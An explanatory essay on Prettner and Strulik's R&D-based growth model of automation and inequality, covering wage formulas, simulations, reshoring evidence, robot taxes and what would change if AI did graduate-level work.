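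Prettner and Strulik changed direction in March 2017 with *The Lost Race Against the Machine*, in which they note that their 2013 model had left out both automation and inequality. They wrote most of the first draft while Strulik was a visiting research fellow at Monash University in Australia. The title refers to *Race Against the Machine* (2011), in which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued that new technology makes firms more productive but removes the need for many kinds of work. Prettner and Strulik wanted to express that idea in an R&D-based growth model.

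In the models of Romer and Jones, new ideas make workers in general more productive. In the automation model, researchers design machines that do the work of low-skilled people, so only high-skilled workers benefit from them.

### Machines and wages

High-skilled workers here are people with a college degree. Output is

Y = L_c^(1−α) × (L_s^α + Σ x_i^α)

L_c is the number of graduates working in production, L_s is the number of low-skilled workers, and x_i is the quantity of machines of type i. Σ sums over all the machine types that researchers have designed so far. Inside the bracket, machines and low-skilled workers can replace each other. The term for graduates multiplies the whole bracket, so graduates produce more whenever the bracket grows.

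If workers earn what the last of them adds to output, the low-skilled wage is

α × (L_c / L_s)^(1−α)

The formula for the low-skilled wage contains no term for machines or technology. If α is 0.55 and 70% of workers are low-skilled, 28% are graduates in production and 2% do research, the low-skilled wage is about 0.36 however many types of machine exist. The graduate wage is (1−α) × Y / L_c, which rises with output. The table shows the effect of doubling the machine part of the bracket from an invented starting value of 0.8.

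| | Machine part 0.8 | Machine part 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.91 | 1.37 |
| Low-skilled wage | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Graduate wage | 1.47 | 2.19 |
| Graduate wage relative to low-skilled wage | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Share of output paid to production workers | 73% | 64% |

The fourth row shows the skill premium, the wage of high-skilled workers relative to that of low-skilled workers. The last row shows the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. As the number of machines grows, the labour share falls towards 1 − α, or 45%, and high-skilled workers receive almost all of it. Both groups save the same fraction of their wages, so wealth becomes unequal along with pay.

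Prettner and Strulik call low-skilled workers "absolute losers" and describe machines as a perfect substitute for them. In their model, however, more machines leave the low-skilled wage unchanged, so these workers fall behind but don't become poorer. If a robot could do exactly the same job as a person, the wage would fall as robots became cheaper.

### Who gets a degree

A rising skill premium gives people a reason to go to college, and as more of them do, low-skilled workers become scarcer and their wage rises a little. Prettner and Strulik assume that this process has a limit. Ability, a, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a degree takes up a share of a young person's time equal to

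ψ / a − θ

where ψ (psi) and θ (theta) determine how demanding college is. Nobody can spend more than all of their time studying, so people with ability below ψ/(1+θ) never graduate, however large the premium. With the values in the first calibration, that is 0.8/1.55, or about 52% of the population. Proposition 7 of the draft gives the same expression by mistake as the share of people who do graduate.

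The draft also contains an algebra mistake in the formula for how many people study at a given premium. Solving its own starting condition shows that people stay out of college if their ability is below

ψ / (1 + θ − (w_s/w_c)^k)

where w_s/w_c is the low-skilled wage divided by the graduate wage and k is 0.25 in the calibration. The printed formula has e^k × (w_s/w_c) in place of the power. The 52% limit is the same in both versions, because w_s/w_c goes to zero. The path towards it is very different. For 30% of people to have degrees, graduates must earn about three times as much as other workers under the printed formula and about 36 times as much under the corrected one. If the simulations used the printed formula, their timing of the rise in education is unreliable.

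Prettner and Strulik chose ψ and θ, along with the technology parameters, so that about 30% of the simulated population had degrees at the end of the twentieth century. The limit is therefore not based on any measurement of ability. In their second calibration, 56% of people can never graduate.

### Two simulations

The first simulation starts in 1900, with a constant population and Romer's φ = 1. Low-skilled wages end about 1.4 times as high as they began, but there are fewer low-skilled workers by then, so their total pay ends 7% lower. Graduate wages rise with technology throughout, and inequality keeps rising.

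Prettner and Strulik then raised research productivity (δ) in their model from 1.6 to 2, which made both the economy and inequality grow faster. This contradicts Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) that faster growth reduces inequality by lowering the value of capital relative to income. Their result follows almost directly from the assumption that all new technology replaces low-skilled labour.

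The simulation's starting date is a more awkward problem. Prettner and Strulik accept that until the 1990s it was reasonable to think of new technology as making workers in general more productive, yet their simulation begins in 1900 and all new technology in it is automation. The simulated 40% rise in low-skilled wages therefore doesn't show what happened in the twentieth century, and the simulation makes more sense as a picture of a possible future.

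They designed the second simulation to answer an objection. In February 2017 a *New York Times* editorial argued that if robots were rapidly replacing workers, output per worker would be surging, but its growth had slowed. The economist Jared Bernstein made the same point. Prettner and Strulik followed Jones in setting φ below 1, at 0.7, and fitted the model to American data from 1950 onwards. In this simulation, productivity growth falls slowly, to about 1% a year at the end of the twenty-first century, while inequality still rises. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has it all, rises towards 0.57. The simulated share of graduates rises more slowly than the real one, which may mean that people go to college for reasons other than pay.

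The simulation shows that slow productivity growth and rising inequality from automation can occur together, but not that automation was rapid. All technological progress in the model is automation, so slower progress means slower automation, which is what the *Times* and Bernstein were saying.

An extension of the model adds unemployment. The government taxes all wages at 2% and pays the money to people without work. Because graduate wages keep rising, benefits rise from 52% of the low-skilled wage early in the twenty-first century to 60% by its end, and more low-skilled people choose not to work. In a second 2017 version of *The lost race against the machine*, Prettner and Strulik replaced this choice with involuntary unemployment, which arises because workers care about whether their wages are fair.

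### New tasks, and factories that come home

Prettner and Strulik compare their model with two from 2016 in which research is better for workers, one by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo and one by David Hémous and Morten Olsen. In both, research creates new tasks or products that at first require human labor, though firms may later spend money to automate the work. Low-skilled wages rise when new work appears and may fall when firms automate it. Better automation can even raise these wages eventually, because it makes inventing new products more profitable.

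Prettner and Strulik use a car factory to explain how their model differs from the other two. In their model researchers invent robots that assemble cars, and in the other two they invent new parts for people to assemble. They acknowledge that real research does both. What happens to low-skilled workers then depends on whether new work appears faster than firms automate the old. The automation model cannot show which is faster, because it contains no new work for low-skilled people. Its advantage is that people choose their education, whereas the other two take skills as given.

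Some new work at home comes from production that returns from abroad. Companies moved many factories to countries with low wages, but as robots improve, producing at home can become cheaper again. Strulik and Prettner studied this "reshoring" with Astrid Krenz in *Robots, reshoring, and the lot of low-skilled workers* (2021), measuring it with international data on which industries buy from which countries. In manufacturing, one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 3.5% more reshoring.

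A firm that has already decided to bring production home may buy robots for that purpose, so the 3.5% could partly reflect reshoring causing robot purchases. Krenz, Prettner and Strulik therefore predicted robot use at home from robot numbers in countries with similar industries, which a firm's own plans should not affect. The estimated effect fell to 2.5%, a working-paper figure reported in the Global Labor Organization's *Low-Skilled Worker Perspectives in the Face of Robots and Reshoring* (2020). The method can still go wrong if something else, such as rising wages in China, leads firms in all these countries both to buy robots and to bring production home.

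Where reshoring increased, high-skilled workers had higher wages and more jobs, but low-skilled workers did not. This fits the automation model better than the hope that new production brings new low-skilled work, although it covers only production that became profitable to move because of robots. The study also found that tariffs increase reshoring, but it found no sign that reshoring helps the workers who lost factory jobs, which weakens the case for using tariffs to restore those jobs.

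### Redistribution and robot taxes

In *Innovation, automation, and inequality*, published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, Prettner and Strulik (2020) warn that when growth enriches only graduates, standard policies that tax them and give the money to everyone else can have unintended effects on inequality, growth and welfare. In the 2019 working paper version, Prettner and Strulik (2019) conclude that such redistribution can't easily raise the incomes of low-skilled people as long as people choose their education and firms choose how much research to do. This holds whether the government pays for it with a progressive tax on wages or with a robot tax, a tax on the use of machines that replace workers.

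The low-skilled wage formula suggests why. Suppose that higher taxes on graduates lead two in every hundred people to skip college, so that L_c falls from 0.28 to 0.26 and L_s rises from 0.70 to 0.72. The low-skilled wage then drops by about 4.5%, and low-skilled workers are better off only if government transfers exceed that loss. Having fewer graduates also means having fewer researchers. Education subsidies have a similar problem. Their effect depends on how the government funds them, and they can even reduce education, presumably because some of the taxes that fund them make a degree less rewarding.

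Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, favour a robot tax, but only for a few decades. In their model, which has similar features, robots replace workers in routine jobs and help those in non-routine jobs. People choose between the two kinds of job before they start work and cannot switch later. The government can see how much people earn, but not what kind of work they do or for how many hours. This limits how generous it can be to people on low incomes, because highly paid workers could cut their hours and collect the same support. A robot tax narrows the wage gap and makes this less tempting, so the government can give routine workers more support.

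In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best tax on robots is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and nothing after that. Older routine workers chose their occupation long ago, so helping them does not discourage anyone from learning new skills. Younger people can still choose, and the government does better to support them less, so that more of them train for non-routine jobs. Once the older workers retire, there is no longer a reason for the tax. Governments would find it hard to keep to this plan, because every later decade will have routine workers who can no longer switch, and bringing back the tax to help them will again look attractive.

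The tax that Bill Gates proposed in 2017 was instead meant to replace the income tax that governments lose when robots take jobs. Guerreiro and colleagues see no need for that, because automation raises total tax revenue in their model.

Prettner and Strulik's results are closer to this than they first appear, because they also find that redistribution clearly benefits the poor when the level of higher education is fixed, as it already is for people in mid-career. The main disagreement is about how machines develop and affect wages. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that robots get cheaper over time with or without a tax, whereas in an R&D-based model a robot tax makes new machines less profitable and so slows the research behind them. In the 2017 wage formula, having fewer machines does not raise low-skilled pay, so a robot tax can help low-skilled workers only through its revenue. Guerreiro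 and colleagues instead have robots and routine workers competing for the same tasks, which seems more realistic for a factory. Their argument for helping older workers is convincing, but they leave out the harm to research, and the tax they recommend is small even without counting that harm.

### When machines can do graduate work

The 2017 draft leaves out AI that does high-skilled work. Prettner and Strulik write near the start that including it would make the model more realistic without changing the main results. They are less sure in the conclusion, where they call the assumption that some high-skilled work cannot be automated "a more serious simplification" and suggest letting newer machines replace more and more of that work.

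AI systems now write software and prove mathematical theorems, work that only graduates can do in the model, so its assumption about what machines can do is out of date. Whether its wage predictions are also out of date depends on how much graduate work employers hand over to AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026), Growiec and Prettner write that AI's transformative effects on the economy are still to come.

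The production equation can be used to illustrate what could happen if AI did the same production work as graduates and doubled the total amount of it, while everything else stayed as in the first column of the table above. The low-skilled wage would rise by 37%, from 0.36 to 0.50, because low-skilled workers would have twice as much skilled work to support them. The graduate wage would fall by 32%, from 1.47 to 1.00, and the skill premium would halve. Firms would respond by installing more machines, which would soften the fall in graduate pay without reversing it. The owners of AI would receive half of the 45% of output that previously went to graduates in production.

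A smaller premium would also give people less reason to go to college, and if AI can do research, growth no longer depends on the number of scientists. The main results therefore hold only while AI does a small part of graduate work. If it does more, the model's best-known prediction, that the pay gap between graduates and other workers keeps widening, is the most likely to fail. The gain for low-skilled workers is less certain than it looks from the numbers, since it relies on the same formula, in which machines can never lower these workers' pay.

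### The return of servants

In 2017, Prettner and Strulik expected to learn little from adding services to the model, because machines could take over many service jobs as well. Krenz and Strulik (2025) later studied one kind of service work in *Automation and the fall and rise of the servant economy*, asking why Americans stopped employing servants and then began paying for help in the home again. In their model, calibrated to the United States from 1900 to 2020, a household can do a task itself, use a machine or pay someone else.

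Until 1960, machines in the home replaced servants but did not free people for much more paid work, because new household tasks filled the time. After 1960, automation in firms raised the skill premium, and servants came back. A graduate who earns four times as much as a cleaner can pay for four hours of cleaning with one extra hour of work (ignoring tax), while at equal wages there is little to gain from hiring anyone. Data on American metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2020 support the links from automation to inequality and from inequality to the use of servants.

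This gives low-skilled workers a source of jobs that the 2017 model lacks, but those jobs depend on the wage gap staying wide. If AI reduced graduate pay, demand for household help would probably fall too.

Prettner has since turned, without Strulik, to transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. He and Growiec conclude that even a small risk of such AI causing human extinction justifies far more spending on AI safety.
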